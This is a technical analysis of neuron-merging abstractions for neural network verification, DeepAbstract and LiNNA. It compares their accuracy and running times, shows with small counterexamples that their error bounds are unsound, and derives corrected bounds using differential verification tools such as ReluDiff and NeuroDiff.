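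If both methods keep the same neurons, projection never gives a larger Euclidean distance on the samples than merging does, because merging is the special case of projection with one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. For B, projection reduces the distance from 2.24 to zero. For the neuron with the vector $(1.1, 0, 1.9)$ that k-means merged into A in the earlier example, projection gives the coefficient 0.98 and reduces the distance only from 0.141 to 0.134, while the largest error on a single sample rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Weighted sums therefore help most with neurons that clustering could not have merged well.

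LiNNA also differs from *DeepAbstract* in the activations it compares. *DeepAbstract* reruns the samples through the partly reduced network before reducing each layer, whereas Chau and colleagues describe recording the activations of all layers in the original network and fitting the coefficients to those. The coefficients then cannot adapt to errors from earlier layers, but each replacement's deviation is measured from the original neuron, which is required for a proof about the original network.

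### Test accuracy and running time

Chau and colleagues tested LiNNA on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. In their notation, a 3×100 network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They measured the abstract network's accuracy at a range of reduction rates (the share of neurons removed), using test images not used for training or abstraction.

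On 3×100 networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, accuracy stayed roughly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons, but on a 3×2500 network for CIFAR-10 it did not. Chau and colleagues suspect that this is due to the size and accuracy of the original network, since good fully connected networks are harder to train for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. They note that their approach assumes the network contains redundant neurons, and their other results fit this assumption. Without a relevant loss of accuracy, LiNNA could remove up to 50% of the neurons of a 6×50 FashionMNIST network, up to 70% of a 6×200 FashionMNIST network, and up to 80% on MNIST networks with four hidden layers of at least 400 neurons.

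On the MNIST 3×100 network, LiNNA was more accurate than *DeepAbstract* at every reduction rate, with either method of choosing the basis, and the results on FashionMNIST were similar. Křetínský and Mohr helped develop both methods, so unfamiliar or careless use of DeepAbstract is unlikely to explain the gap. With DeepAbstract, Ashok and colleagues removed only 15.5% of the neurons from a 3×100 MNIST network when they allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, though that network was trained separately and "roughly stable" is a looser standard than a one-point limit.

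The two methods differ both in which neurons they keep and in how they replace the rest, so the comparison doesn't show which difference produces the advantage. An experiment with the *LiNNA* code could separate the two effects, since the code can also choose the basis by k-means and then compute coefficients for the removed neurons. If this combination came close to LiNNA's accuracy, the advantage would come from the weighted sums.

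Within LiNNA, the choice of method affected accuracy much less than running time. Greedy selection was more accurate than the variance heuristic on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10. Projection and linear programming gave similar accuracy. The median times for abstracting MNIST networks, over all reduction rates and with coefficients computed by projection, were as follows.

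| Method | 3×100 | 5×100 | 7×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiNNA, variance heuristic | 1.5 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |
| LiNNA, greedy selection | 56 s | 120 s | 230 s |
| DeepAbstract | 187 s | 1,142 s | 2,419 s |

Linear programming took far longer. On the 3×100 network, greedy selection with linear programming took a median of 5,807 seconds (over an hour and a half). The variance heuristic with linear programming took a median of 17.5 seconds and a mean of 16.5, although the paper's main text gives an average of 2 seconds. Chau and colleagues recommend the variance heuristic with projection, and mean this version when they write "LiNNA" without further detail. Its running time hardly depends on network size, with a median of 1.4 seconds for a 4×50 network and 2.6 seconds for a 4×400 network.

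The times for *DeepAbstract* deserve less trust than the accuracy results. Ashok and colleagues reported times between 14 and 214 seconds for abstracting seven networks, the largest with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, while Chau and colleagues needed 187 seconds for one of the smallest. Chau and colleagues also measured a shorter median time for the 6×100 network (756 seconds) than for the 5×100 network. Different computers, or a different way of searching for the number of clusters, could explain such gaps. These gaps matter little for verification, because the user abstracts a network once and can use the result for every query about it.

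LiNNA's accuracy at high reduction rates could make it valuable for verification. If the removed neurons were spread evenly over the layers, a 60% reduction would leave 40 neurons out of every 100. The operation count for DeepPoly's back-substitution, which grows with the cube of the width, would then fall to about 6% of the original. But Chau and colleagues did not run a verifier on the original or abstract networks, or prove any property of them. They present LiNNA as a transformation that could later serve as a first step before verification, and they leave that test to future work. LiVe Lab's *Abstraction of Neural Network*, a short description by the group behind both tools, says that they reduce a network's size "while keeping guarantees". Mohr's dissertation, *Safer AI via Exploiting the Structure of Learned Systems* (2025), describes the contribution more precisely as error bounds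 on the difference between the networks and an empirical improvement on related approaches.

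## Do the original error bounds make the result sound?

"Keeping guarantees" depends on theorems that bound the difference between the abstract network and the original. DeepAbstract has three and LiNNA has one. Lifting a proof to the original network requires a bound that holds for every input in the query region, so each theorem must cover all of those inputs and give a correct formula for them. The small networks used as tests below are not from either paper, but they follow the papers' definitions, and readers can check every number by hand.

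### The theorems in DeepAbstract

All three theorems use the same measure of how far a neuron is from its replacement. For a neuron $i$ whose cluster has the representative $r$, Ashok and colleagues define

$$\epsilon_i = \lVert a_i - a_r \rVert ,$$

the Euclidean length of the gap between the two activation vectors. For neuron B in the three-neuron example this is about 0.14, slightly more than the gap of 0.1 on any single sample. Where a formula needs one number for a whole cluster, the sensible reading is the largest $\epsilon_i$ in it.

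Theorem 1 follows the error from layer to layer. The vector $err^{(\ell)} = \tilde z^{(\ell)} - z^{(\ell)}$ lists the errors in layer $\ell$, and a removed neuron counts as having its representative's output. For every input in the sample set,

$$|err^{(\ell+1)}| \le |W^{(\ell)}\, err^{(\ell)}| + \epsilon^{(\ell+1)},$$

where the absolute values apply to each entry separately. The first term is the error inherited from the previous layer, and the second is the new error from merging neurons in layer $\ell+1$. In the three-neuron example, the error on sample 1 is $-0.1$ for B and zero for A and C. The weights $(0.5, 0.3, -1)$ turn this into $-0.03$, which is the gap calculated earlier.

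The theorem is correct if $err^{(\ell)}$ contains the actual errors with their signs, because the input of layer $\ell+1$ then changes by exactly $W^{(\ell)} err^{(\ell)}$ and a ReLU never enlarges a change. An intermediate step in the proof by Ashok and colleagues incorrectly bounds the change in output by $|\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(\ell)} err^{(\ell)})|$. This bound is zero whenever a neuron's input falls, but a neuron whose input falls from 1 to 0 lowers its output by 1. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because the final formula uses $|W^{(\ell)} err^{(\ell)}|$ instead.

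Theorem 2 adds a perturbation $\delta$ of the input:

$$|err_{total}| \le |\tilde W^{(L)} \cdots \tilde W^{(1)} \delta| + |err^{(L)}| .$$

The last weight matrix should be $\tilde W^{(L-1)}$ under the paper's numbering. Ashok and colleagues suggest a "direct (but naïve)" way to verify robustness with this bound. It gives each output a range of $\tilde D(x)$ plus or minus the error, and the network passes if the lower end of one range lies above the upper ends of all the others. They expect these ranges to be too wide to prove much, so they lift the bounds of DeepPoly instead.

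Theorem 3 describes the lifting. Let $\tilde W_+$ contain the positive entries of a weight matrix of the abstract network, with zeros elsewhere, and let $\tilde W_-$ contain the negative entries. Starting from the box around the input, the theorem computes for each layer

$$\hat u^{(\ell)} = \max\big(0,\ \tilde W_+^{(\ell-1)}(\hat u^{(\ell-1)} + \epsilon^{(\ell-1)}) + \tilde W_-^{(\ell-1)}(\hat l^{(\ell-1)} - \epsilon^{(\ell-1)}) + \tilde b^{(\ell)}\big),$$

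$$\hat l^{(\ell)} = \max\big(0,\ \tilde W_+^{(\ell-1)}(\hat l^{(\ell-1)} - \epsilon^{(\ell-1)}) + \tilde W_-^{(\ell-1)}(\hat u^{(\ell-1)} + \epsilon^{(\ell-1)}) + \tilde b^{(\ell)}\big),$$

and leaves out the maximum in the output layer. This is interval arithmetic with one addition. Before applying the weights, the formula widens each representative's interval by $\epsilon$ on both sides, so that it should also cover the neurons that the representative replaces. According to the theorem, the interval $[\hat l, \hat u]$ contains the bounds $[l, u]$ that DeepPoly would have computed on the original network.

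Ashok and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network in which one neuron replaces another. On the abstract network, DeepPoly gives the first output the range $[5, 13]$ and the second the range $[0, 4]$, so the first is always larger. The lifted ranges are $[5 - 2\epsilon,\ 13 + 2\epsilon]$ and $[-\epsilon,\ 4 + \epsilon]$. The proof also holds for the original network if $5 - 2\epsilon > 4 + \epsilon$, which means $\epsilon < 1/3$. They have no value for $\epsilon$ because they picked the neurons by hand.

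The printed formula hardly uses DeepPoly. It starts from the input box and applies its own interval arithmetic, without the back-substitution that makes DeepPoly's bounds tight. In the proof, DeepPoly's bounds on the original network also appear as plain interval bounds. Plain intervals tend to become very wide over six hidden layers, so the program that Ashok and colleagues ran may use more of DeepPoly's results than the formula does.

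### LiNNA's bound and the depth of the network

Chau and colleagues prove one error theorem for their weighted sums. It needs four numbers:

- $\lambda$, the largest factor by which the activation function can enlarge a change, which is 1 for ReLU
- $\lVert W \rVert$, the largest norm of any weight matrix in the network
- $\epsilon$, the largest deviation of any removed neuron from its weighted sum on any input in the sample set
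- $\eta$, an upper limit on $\big|\sum_i W_{*,i} \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\big|$, which measures how much weight the removed neurons $i$ pass on to the basis neurons $j$

With $a = \lambda(\lVert W \rVert + \eta)$ and $b = \lambda \lVert W \rVert \epsilon$, the outputs of the two networks satisfy

$$\lVert \tilde N(x) - N(x) \rVert \le b\, \frac{1 - a^{L-1}}{1 - a}$$

for every $x$ in the sample set.

Take a ReLU network with three hidden layers, so $L = 5$, and let $\lVert W \rVert = 3$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Then $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.03$, and the bound is

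$$0.03 \cdot \frac{1 - 3.5^4}{1 - 3.5} = 0.03 \cdot 59.625 \approx 1.79 .$$

If each removed neuron deviates by 0.01, the bound allows an output error of up to 1.79. With this bound, a proof on the abstract network would carry over to the original only if the abstract network's two highest outputs differed by more than 3.58.

The fraction in the formula is the sum $1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{L-2}$. If $d$ bounds the error in one layer, then $a\,d + b$ bounds it in the next, so each layer multiplies the bound by $a$ and adds $b$ for the new error. When $a$ is greater than 1, the highest power soon dominates the sum. With the same numbers, six hidden layers give a bound of about 77 and eight give about 946. The bound would level off only if $a$ were below 1, which requires very small weights.

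Actual errors usually grow more slowly than the worst-case bound because positive and negative weights let some errors cancel, and a ReLU that outputs zero in both networks passes on no error. Neither effect is guaranteed, so the bound leaves both out. It also uses the network's largest norm, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ for every layer. Chau and colleagues describe the error they measure in practice as "dramatically smaller than the worst-case bounds" and the theoretical bound as "still not very practical".

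The original error bounds use $\lVert W \rVert_1$ without defining the norm, and the choice affects whether they are sound. The 1-norm of a matrix usually means the largest column sum of absolute values, which here measures the outgoing weights of a single neuron. Suppose ten removed neurons each feed the same output neuron with weight 1, and each replacement is too high by 0.01. The output is then wrong by 0.1, but every column sum is 1, so the one-layer bound gives only 0.01. The bound needs the largest row sum, which adds up the absolute weights coming into one neuron. With 100 incoming weights of average size 0.05, that sum is already 5.

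Chau and colleagues compare their theorem with an older bound for bisimulation, a method that merges neurons with nearly equal incoming weights and biases. They consider it a drawback that the older bound depends on the norm of one specific input $x$. For verification this is closer to an advantage, because the formula applies to any $x$ and the norm of $x$ has a largest value in a box, so the older bound can cover a whole query region. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that comparing weights can provide guarantees for any input, whereas an abstraction built from activations relies on later inputs being similar to the samples.

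### Sampled deviation in a proof about a box

No error bound is needed on the sample set. The set is finite, so one can run both networks on every sample and subtract the outputs to get the exact error. An error theorem helps with verification only if it covers inputs outside the sample set. Chau and colleagues do not extend their theorem that far. In Ashok and colleagues' Theorem 3, the input ranges over the whole box, but $\epsilon$ still comes from the sample set.

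A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to test this step:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad y = z_1 - z_2 .$$

Suppose the samples are the inputs 0 and 1, and the query region is the box $[0.5, 1.5]$ around the sample 1. Both neurons output 0 on the first sample and 1 on the second, so they have the same activation vector, $(0, 1)$. Then $\epsilon = 0$, and the method can merge them with no apparent error. If $z_1$ is the representative, its outgoing weight becomes $1 + (-1) = 0$, and the abstract network outputs 0 for every input.

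| Input $x$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Original output | Abstract output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sample) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (sample) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Theorem 3 starts with $\hat l^{(1)} = 0.5$ and $\hat u^{(1)} = 1.5$. The representative has an incoming weight of 1 and no bias, so its interval is also $[0.5, 1.5]$, and widening it by $\epsilon = 0$ has no effect. The formula then multiplies it by the outgoing weight 0, which gives the lifted bound $[0, 0]$ for the output. In the query region, however, the original network computes

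$$y = x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x ,$$

which falls from 0.5 at the left end of the box to −0.5 at the right end. The lifted bound is right at $x = 1$, the sample, and wrong at every other point of the box. DeepPoly on the original network gives exactly $[-0.5, 0.5]$, because both ReLUs stay on their positive side there, and this interval is not inside $[0, 0]$ as the theorem requires.

The error can produce a false proof of robustness. If we add a second output neuron that always equals 0.25, the original network chooses the second label at $x = 1$, where the first output is 0. The lifted bounds for the two outputs are $[0, 0]$ and $[0.25, 0.25]$, so the method certifies that the label stays the same throughout the box. But in the original network, the first output exceeds 0.25 for every $x$ below 0.75, so the label changes on a quarter of the box. The method is therefore not sound in the sense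 defined at the beginning.

The deviation between neurons on sampled inputs does not bound their deviation over the whole region. For any $k > 1$, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(kx - (k-1))$ still has activation vector $(0, 1)$ on the inputs $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. At $x = 1.5$ it differs from $z_1$ by $0.5(k-1)$, which is 0.5 for $k = 2$, as in the example, and 5 for $k = 11$.

The Euclidean length in the definition of $\epsilon$ gives some protection in practice. If two neurons typically differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 samples, the length of the gap is $0.01 \cdot \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, a hundred times the typical difference. An $\epsilon$ of this size may well cover the deviation in a small box around an image. But the margin depends on the number of samples and on how much the neurons differ on them, and it disappears when the neurons agree on every sample. It also makes the lifted intervals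 much wider than needed to cover the sampled gaps, so it may prevent proofs of true properties as well as false ones.

LiNNA's theorem uses the largest deviation on any single sample, so it doesn't have this margin. Chau and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons from a 3×100 network and compared the deviations on MNIST test images with the largest deviation on the data used for the abstraction. The test deviations were small relative to that maximum on average, but for some neurons a test image produced a larger deviation than any sample had. So even ordinary images can exceed a sampled maximum, without a search of the input box for the worst case.

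### Cancelling weights

Now suppose $\epsilon$ is computed over the whole query region. In the two-neuron network, the representative and the removed neuron differ by $|x - (2x-1)| = |1 - x|$, which is at most 0.5 in the box. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula widens the representative's interval from $[0.5, 1.5]$ to $[0, 2]$. It then multiplies both ends by the outgoing weight of 0, so the lifted bound is again $[0, 0]$.

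The formula would give the same result for $\epsilon = 1000$, because it adds the deviation to the representative's interval before applying the summed weight, in which the original weights $+1$ and $-1$ have already cancelled. The actual error comes only from the removed neuron, and its size is the absolute value of that neuron's outgoing weight times the deviation, here $|-1| \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$. Widening the abstract output by this amount in both directions would give $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the true range.

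Partial cancellation also makes the bound unsound. If the output is $z_1 - 0.9\, z_2$, the merged neuron has the weight 0.1, and the lifted bound with $\epsilon = 0.5$ is $[0, 0.2]$. The original network computes $0.9 - 0.8x$, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.5 in the box. If a cluster has ten neurons whose outgoing weights have equal size $w$ and random sign, the sum of these weights has an average size of about $2.5w$, whereas the weights of the nine removed neurons have a total size of $9w$. The formula would then allow for less than a third of the possible error.

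The mistake is in Appendix A.3 of the paper, in the proof of Theorem 3. For a cluster $C$ with representative $r$, and with $w^+$ short for $\max(0, w)$, Ashok and colleagues write

$$\tilde w_r^+ (\hat u_r + \epsilon_r) - \sum_{m \in C} w_m^+ u_m = \sum_{m \in C} w_m^+ (\hat u_r + \epsilon_r) - \sum_{m \in C} w_m^+ u_m .$$

They justify this by the merge rule $\tilde w_r = \sum_m w_m$. But the positive part of a sum equals the sum of the positive parts only if the cluster does not contain both positive and negative weights. For the weights 1 and −1, the positive part of the sum is 0, but the sum of the positive parts is 1. With $\epsilon_r = 0.5$, the left-hand side is $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ and the right-hand side is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The proof needs the left-hand side to be at least zero.

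The next step of the calculation uses the sampled deviation. Ashok and colleagues conclude that the right-hand side is not negative because $\hat u_r + \epsilon_r \ge u_m$ holds "by definition" of $\epsilon_r$ for every neuron $m$ in the cluster. In the example, $\hat u_r$ is 1.5 and the upper bound of the removed neuron is $2 \cdot 1.5 - 1 = 2$. The inequality fails with the sampled value $\epsilon_r = 0$, because $1.5 < 2$, but holds with the region-wide value 0.5, which makes both sides equal to 2.

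Even an $\epsilon$ that holds over the whole region does not make the inequality true by definition, because $\epsilon$ limits how far apart the neurons' actual outputs can be, while $u_m$ is a verifier's bound and can be higher than any output the neuron produces. This affects the theorem's wording more than the method's soundness, which requires containing the original network's true outputs but not DeepPoly's bounds on them.

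Theorem 3's formula bounds the original network's outputs if, for every cluster and every neuron in the next layer, the cluster's outgoing weights to that neuron all have the same sign, so that none cancel, and if $\epsilon$ is a region-wide deviation measured in the original network. DeepAbstract's clustering step ignores these signs. From the second hidden layer on, its activation vectors also come from the partly reduced network, so they do not measure the deviation that Theorem 3 needs, even on the samples.

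### The same problem in the other theorems

Cancellation also affects Theorem 1 when only the size of each error is known, not its sign. Ashok and colleagues define $err^{(\ell)}$ with its sign in the main text, as $\tilde z^{(\ell)} - z^{(\ell)}$, but as the absolute value in the proof, and whether the theorem is true depends on which definition is used.

Suppose that on a single sample neuron E outputs 1.1 and replaces F, which outputs 1.0, while G outputs 3.0 and replaces H, which outputs 3.1. An output neuron has weight $+1$ on F and $-1$ on H. F's replacement is too high by 0.1 and H's is too low by 0.1, so the output changes by

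$$1 \cdot 0.1 + (-1) \cdot (-0.1) = 0.2 .$$

With absolute errors, the formula gives $|1 \cdot 0.1 + (-1) \cdot 0.1| = 0$. It has to use the absolute values of the weights, $|W^{(\ell)}|\,|err^{(\ell)}|$, which gives $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Any bound computed layer by layer from the deviations $\epsilon$ needs the absolute weights too, because $\epsilon$ has no sign. Theorem 1 therefore remains true with signed errors, but using it requires knowing the errors it is supposed to bound.

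The perturbation term of Theorem 2 has the same defect, and no merging is needed to see it. The network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

computes $|x|$. Its first weight matrix contains $1$ and $-1$ and its second contains $1$ and $1$, so their product is 0. According to the theorem, perturbing the input 0 by up to 1 cannot change the output, but at $x = 1$ the output is 1. With absolute values the term is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2$, which is valid though loose. In the proof, Ashok and colleagues rely on $\phi(x) \le x$ and say that it holds for ReLU and tanh. It is false for negative $x$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. The correct statement, which they use in the proof of Theorem 1, is $|\phi(x)| \le |x|$.

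Even with absolute values, Theorem 2 can't be used as proposed. Its proof bounds $|\tilde D(x') - D(x)|$, the gap between the abstract network on the perturbed input $x'$ and the original network on the sample $x$. Robustness of the original network depends on $D(x')$, which does not appear in this expression. In the two-neuron example, the abstract network outputs 0 everywhere and the original outputs 0 at the sample $x = 1$, so the corrected Theorem 2 correctly gives an error of 0. The naïve procedure would then take $[0, 0]$ as the output range of the original network, which is the same false result as before.

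LiNNA's theorem is less exposed to cancellation when each removed neuron has one coefficient of 1, as in clustering. The norm $\lVert W \rVert$, read as the largest row sum, already includes the full weights of the removed neurons, so the bound holds on the sample set whatever the signs are. Weighted sums with large coefficients break it, as in the earlier example that replaces C with $-100$ times A plus $100$ times A's near-copy. If C has an outgoing weight of 1, then

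$$\eta = |1 \cdot (100 - 100)| = 0 .$$

Suppose merging in an earlier layer lowers A by 0.01 and raises the near-copy by 0.01. The replacement for C then rises by $100 \cdot 0.01 + 100 \cdot 0.01 = 2$. If all three neurons feed the next one with weight 1, then $\lVert W \rVert = 3$ in that layer, and the one-layer bound behind the theorem limits the change to $3 \cdot 0.01 = 0.03$. The proof replaces the signed errors of the basis neurons with a common upper limit and then sums the signed coefficients. Summing their absolute values would give $\eta = 200$ instead of 0. So the theorem can fail even on the sample set, although probably only when the method has fitted large coefficients of opposite sign.

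### What the papers claim

Chau and colleagues carefully limit their theorem to the sample set, and they write that no theory yet supports using the small errors they measure. Their phrase "valid over-approximation of the output of the original network" is too broad if read as covering all inputs, but the theorem's conditions make the limit clear.

Ashok and colleagues present their lifting as a "proof-of-concept approach", which is reasonable for an early paper on a new idea. But they also call the procedure sound, and the two-neuron network is a counterexample. The verdicts they lifted to a 6×300 network may all be true, since a false formula can give correct answers, but lifting a verdict with Theorem 3 does not prove it for the original network. Proofs about the abstract network itself are unaffected, so they still apply if that network replaces the original.

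## How can a bound be made to hold for every input in the region?

Lifting a proof to the original network has two problems. The deviation is measured only on the sample set, and the formula applies it after a cluster's outgoing weights have cancelled each other. Algebra alone can fix the cancellation, but finding a deviation that holds over the whole region requires an extra proof for every query, and that proof must take less computation than verifying the original network.

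### The corrected recursion

For a removed neuron $i$ with the representative $r(i)$, let $e_i$ be the region-wide deviation,

$$e_i = \max_x |z_i(x) - z_{r(i)}(x)| ,$$

where $x$ runs over the query region and both outputs come from the original network. For a kept neuron $r$, let $\Delta_r$ be a number that the error $|\tilde z_r - z_r|$ never exceeds in the region. In the first hidden layer every $\Delta_r$ is zero, because the kept neurons there have their original inputs and weights.

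A neuron $s$ in the next layer receives $\sum_r \tilde w_{s,r} \tilde z_r$ in the abstract network and $\sum_i w_{s,i} z_i$ in the original, plus the same bias. To compare the two sums, we subtract one from the other, then add and subtract the term $\sum_r \tilde w_{s,r} z_r$. Since $\tilde w_{s,r}$ is the sum of the original weights in the cluster, this gives

$$\tilde h_s - h_s = \sum_{r \text{ kept}} \tilde w_{s,r}\,(\tilde z_r - z_r) + \sum_{i \text{ removed}} w_{s,i}\,(z_{r(i)} - z_i).$$

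A ReLU never enlarges a change, so taking absolute values gives a bound for the kept neurons of the next layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell+1)} = |\tilde W^{(\ell)}|\,\Delta^{(\ell)} + |W^{(\ell)}|\,e^{(\ell)} .$$

The absolute values apply to each weight separately, and $e$ is zero for kept neurons. This recursion replaces the one in the first theorem of Ashok and colleagues. It uses the merged weights for the error of a representative. Cancellation between weights is valid there because the representative stands for the whole cluster and its error reaches the next neuron only through the merged weight. The recursion multiplies each removed neuron's deviation by the absolute value of that neuron's own weight, so deviations cannot cancel.

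In the two-neuron network, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ represents $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ on the box $[0.5, 1.5]$. The deviation is $|1 - x|$, at most 0.5, and the outgoing weight of $z_2$ is $-1$. The error is therefore at most

$$|0| \cdot 0 + |-1| \cdot 0.5 = 0.5 .$$

The abstract network outputs 0, so the original output must lie in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is the original output's exact range. The bound also removes the false proof of robustness, because the second output leads the first by 0.25 in the abstract network and an error of up to 0.5 can reverse that lead.

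The bound is usually not exact. For example, if the output is $z_1 - 0.9\,z_2$, the abstract network computes $0.1\,x$, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.15, and the error is at most 0.45. Adding the error to both ends gives $[-0.4, 0.6]$, while the true range is $[-0.3, 0.5]$. The computed range is too wide because it adds a positive error to the largest abstract output, which occurs at $x = 1.5$, where the error is negative.

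The recursion also works for LiNNA's weighted sums if $e_i$ is the largest gap between neuron $i$ and its weighted sum in the region. In the earlier example with coefficients $-100$ and $100$, the merged weights are $-99$ and $101$. Errors of 0.01 in the two basis neurons then give a bound of $0.99 + 1.01 = 2$, which equals the actual change that LiNNA's own formula did not account for.

The error bound still grows with depth. With the numbers used for LiNNA's theorem (three hidden layers, deviations of 0.01, absolute weights that sum to 3 for each neuron and merged weights that sum to 3.5), the bound is 0.03 after one layer, 0.135 after two and about 0.50 at the output. LiNNA's formula gave 1.79 because it adds an error for one more layer. With six hidden layers, the recursion gives about 22, which is too large for almost any proof.

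The derivation holds for any choice of clusters, as long as the user proves the values $e_i$. K-means can still choose the clusters from activations on training images, and a poor choice makes some $e_i$ large without making the result false.

### Bounding the difference between two neurons

One way to find $e_i$ is to bound each neuron separately and subtract the intervals. In the example, $z_1$ lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$ and $z_2$ in $[0, 2]$, so their difference lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The resulting deviation, 1.5, is valid but three times the smallest valid value, because the subtraction does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$.

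Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, present a tool of the same name for differential verification, which means proving that two similar networks give nearly the same output on every input in a region. Paulsen and colleagues had in mind networks whose weights someone has rounded or pruned to save memory. They joined a network to an exact copy of itself and asked existing verifiers to prove that the outputs agree. DeepPoly could not do it with any amount of time, and another verifier, ReluVal, ran out of time after several hours. ReluDiff took less than a second, because it computes the difference between matching neurons directly, layer by layer. For a weight $w$ in one network and $w'$ in the other,

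$$w' z' - w z = w'(z' - z) + (w' - w)\,z .$$

This is the same step of adding and subtracting a term as in the corrected recursion.

Two neurons in the same layer of one network are an easier case. They read the same inputs, so $z' - z$ is zero and only the difference in weights remains:

$$h_i - h_r = \sum_k (w_{i,k} - w_{r,k})\, z_k + b_i - b_r .$$

In the example, $h_i - h_r = (2x - 1) - x = x - 1$, which lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The difference $|\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_r)|$ is at most $|h_i - h_r|$, so $e_i \le 0.5$.

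In the first hidden layer the $z_k$ are the inputs themselves, and a linear expression over a box has an exact maximum. If the box has the center $x_0$ and the widths $\delta_k$, then

$$|h_i - h_r| \le \Big|\sum_k v_k x_{0,k} + b_i - b_r\Big| + \sum_k |v_k|\,\delta_k, \qquad v_k = w_{i,k} - w_{r,k} .$$

When both neurons stay active over the whole box, this is the exact deviation. The first part is how much the neurons' activations differ at the image $x_0$, which clustering by activations tries to keep small. The second part depends only on the weights. So two active neurons in the first hidden layer can have the same activation at the image and still have a large deviation around it, unless their weights are also close on the pixels that may vary.

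ReluDiff also distinguishes nine cases, because each of the two ReLUs can be always active, always inactive, or active for only some inputs in the region. This tightens the bound for neurons that are mostly off. Suppose $h_i$ lies in $[-5, -4]$ and $h_r$ in $[-0.3, 0.2]$. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by up to 5.2, but the first neuron always outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.2, so the deviation is at most 0.2.

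An optimizer can also maximize $z_i - z_r$ and $z_r - z_i$ over the region. If it encodes every ReLU exactly, it finds the true deviation, but it may have to check exponentially many cases in the earlier layers. If it replaces each ReLU with linear bounds, as DeepPoly does, each search becomes a linear program, which is much faster to solve and still gives a valid upper bound. Each removed neuron needs two searches, so removing 60 neurons from each of three layers requires solving 360 optimization problems for a single image.

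### Comparing the two networks directly

A differential verifier could bound the output error $\varepsilon$ in one run, without first bounding the deviations. Paulsen and Wang (2020) note in *NeuroDiff* that their tool requires two networks of the same shape, but that a removed neuron can be represented by setting all its incoming weights to zero. An abstract network fits this format once its representatives have the merged outgoing weights.

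NeuroDiff improves on ReluDiff in the step where a difference passes through a ReLU. Suppose $d$ is the difference between the inputs of two matching neurons and lies in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$. Where both ReLUs can switch, ReluDiff keeps only a fixed interval for the difference between the outputs. NeuroDiff bounds it by two sloping lines,

$$\frac{-l\,(d - u)}{u - l} \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h + d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(d - l)}{u - l},$$

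so the bound still depends on $d$ and therefore on the input. Differences from several neurons can then cancel in the next layer. NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable for the difference at a hidden neuron, which preserves more of the cancellation.

Paulsen and Wang demonstrate the gain on a network with two inputs, each ranging over $[-2, 2]$, and two hidden layers of two neurons. They compare it with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the two networks separately gives an output difference in $[-21.83, 21.12]$, and ReluDiff gives about $[-3.11, 2.56]$. The sloping lines narrow this to $[-1.97, 1.42]$, and adding a new variable for one hidden neuron narrows it to $[-1.65, 1.18]$. The lines help only when a verifier carries differences through further layers. They do not tighten the bound on a single deviation $e_i$, because their largest values are the same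 $u$ and $-l$.

In the two-neuron example, this direct comparison also gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$, because both neurons are active throughout the box and the tool can use the exact expressions. In general, though, the comparison pairs a removed neuron with a copy that always outputs zero, so it starts from a difference equal to the neuron's whole output. The neuron's similarity to its representative only appears when their expressions cancel in the next layer, and approximating a ReLU can prevent this. Neither paper's experiments test this situation. They compare networks with copies whose weights Paulsen and colleagues shortened from 32 to 16 bits, which changes a network far less than deleting half of its neurons.

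This comparison also keeps the matrices at full size, because a removed neuron still occupies a row and a column. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff spends most of its time multiplying weight matrices by its symbolic bounds, so proving the error bound this way could take longer than verifying the original network once.

### Starting from a sample inside the region

A sampled deviation becomes a valid region-wide one if we also know how fast the difference between the two neurons can change. A function has the Lipschitz constant $K$ if its value never changes by more than $K$ times the distance between two inputs. If the difference $z_i - z_r$ has this constant in the region, and the region extends a distance $\rho$ from the sample $x_0$, then

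$$e_i \le |z_i(x_0) - z_r(x_0)| + K \rho .$$

In the example, the sample is $x_0 = 1$, where the neurons agree, and the radius is 0.5. The difference $1 - x$ has slope $-1$, so $K = 1$ and the bound is $0 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$, which is exact. Adding the slopes of the two neurons, 1 and 2, gives a cruder constant, $K = 3$, and a bound of 1.5, the same as subtracting the intervals.

For a 784-pixel image, the box allows each pixel to change separately, so $K$ must add up the largest slopes for all pixels. Suppose two active neurons in the first hidden layer have weights with an average size of 0.05, and their weights differ by 0.005 on average. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, adding their separate constants gives a bound of $2 \cdot 784 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.01 \approx 0.78$, while using the constant of their difference gives about 0.04. In deeper layers, the usual crude constant is the product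 of the norms of all earlier weight matrices, so it grows exponentially with depth.

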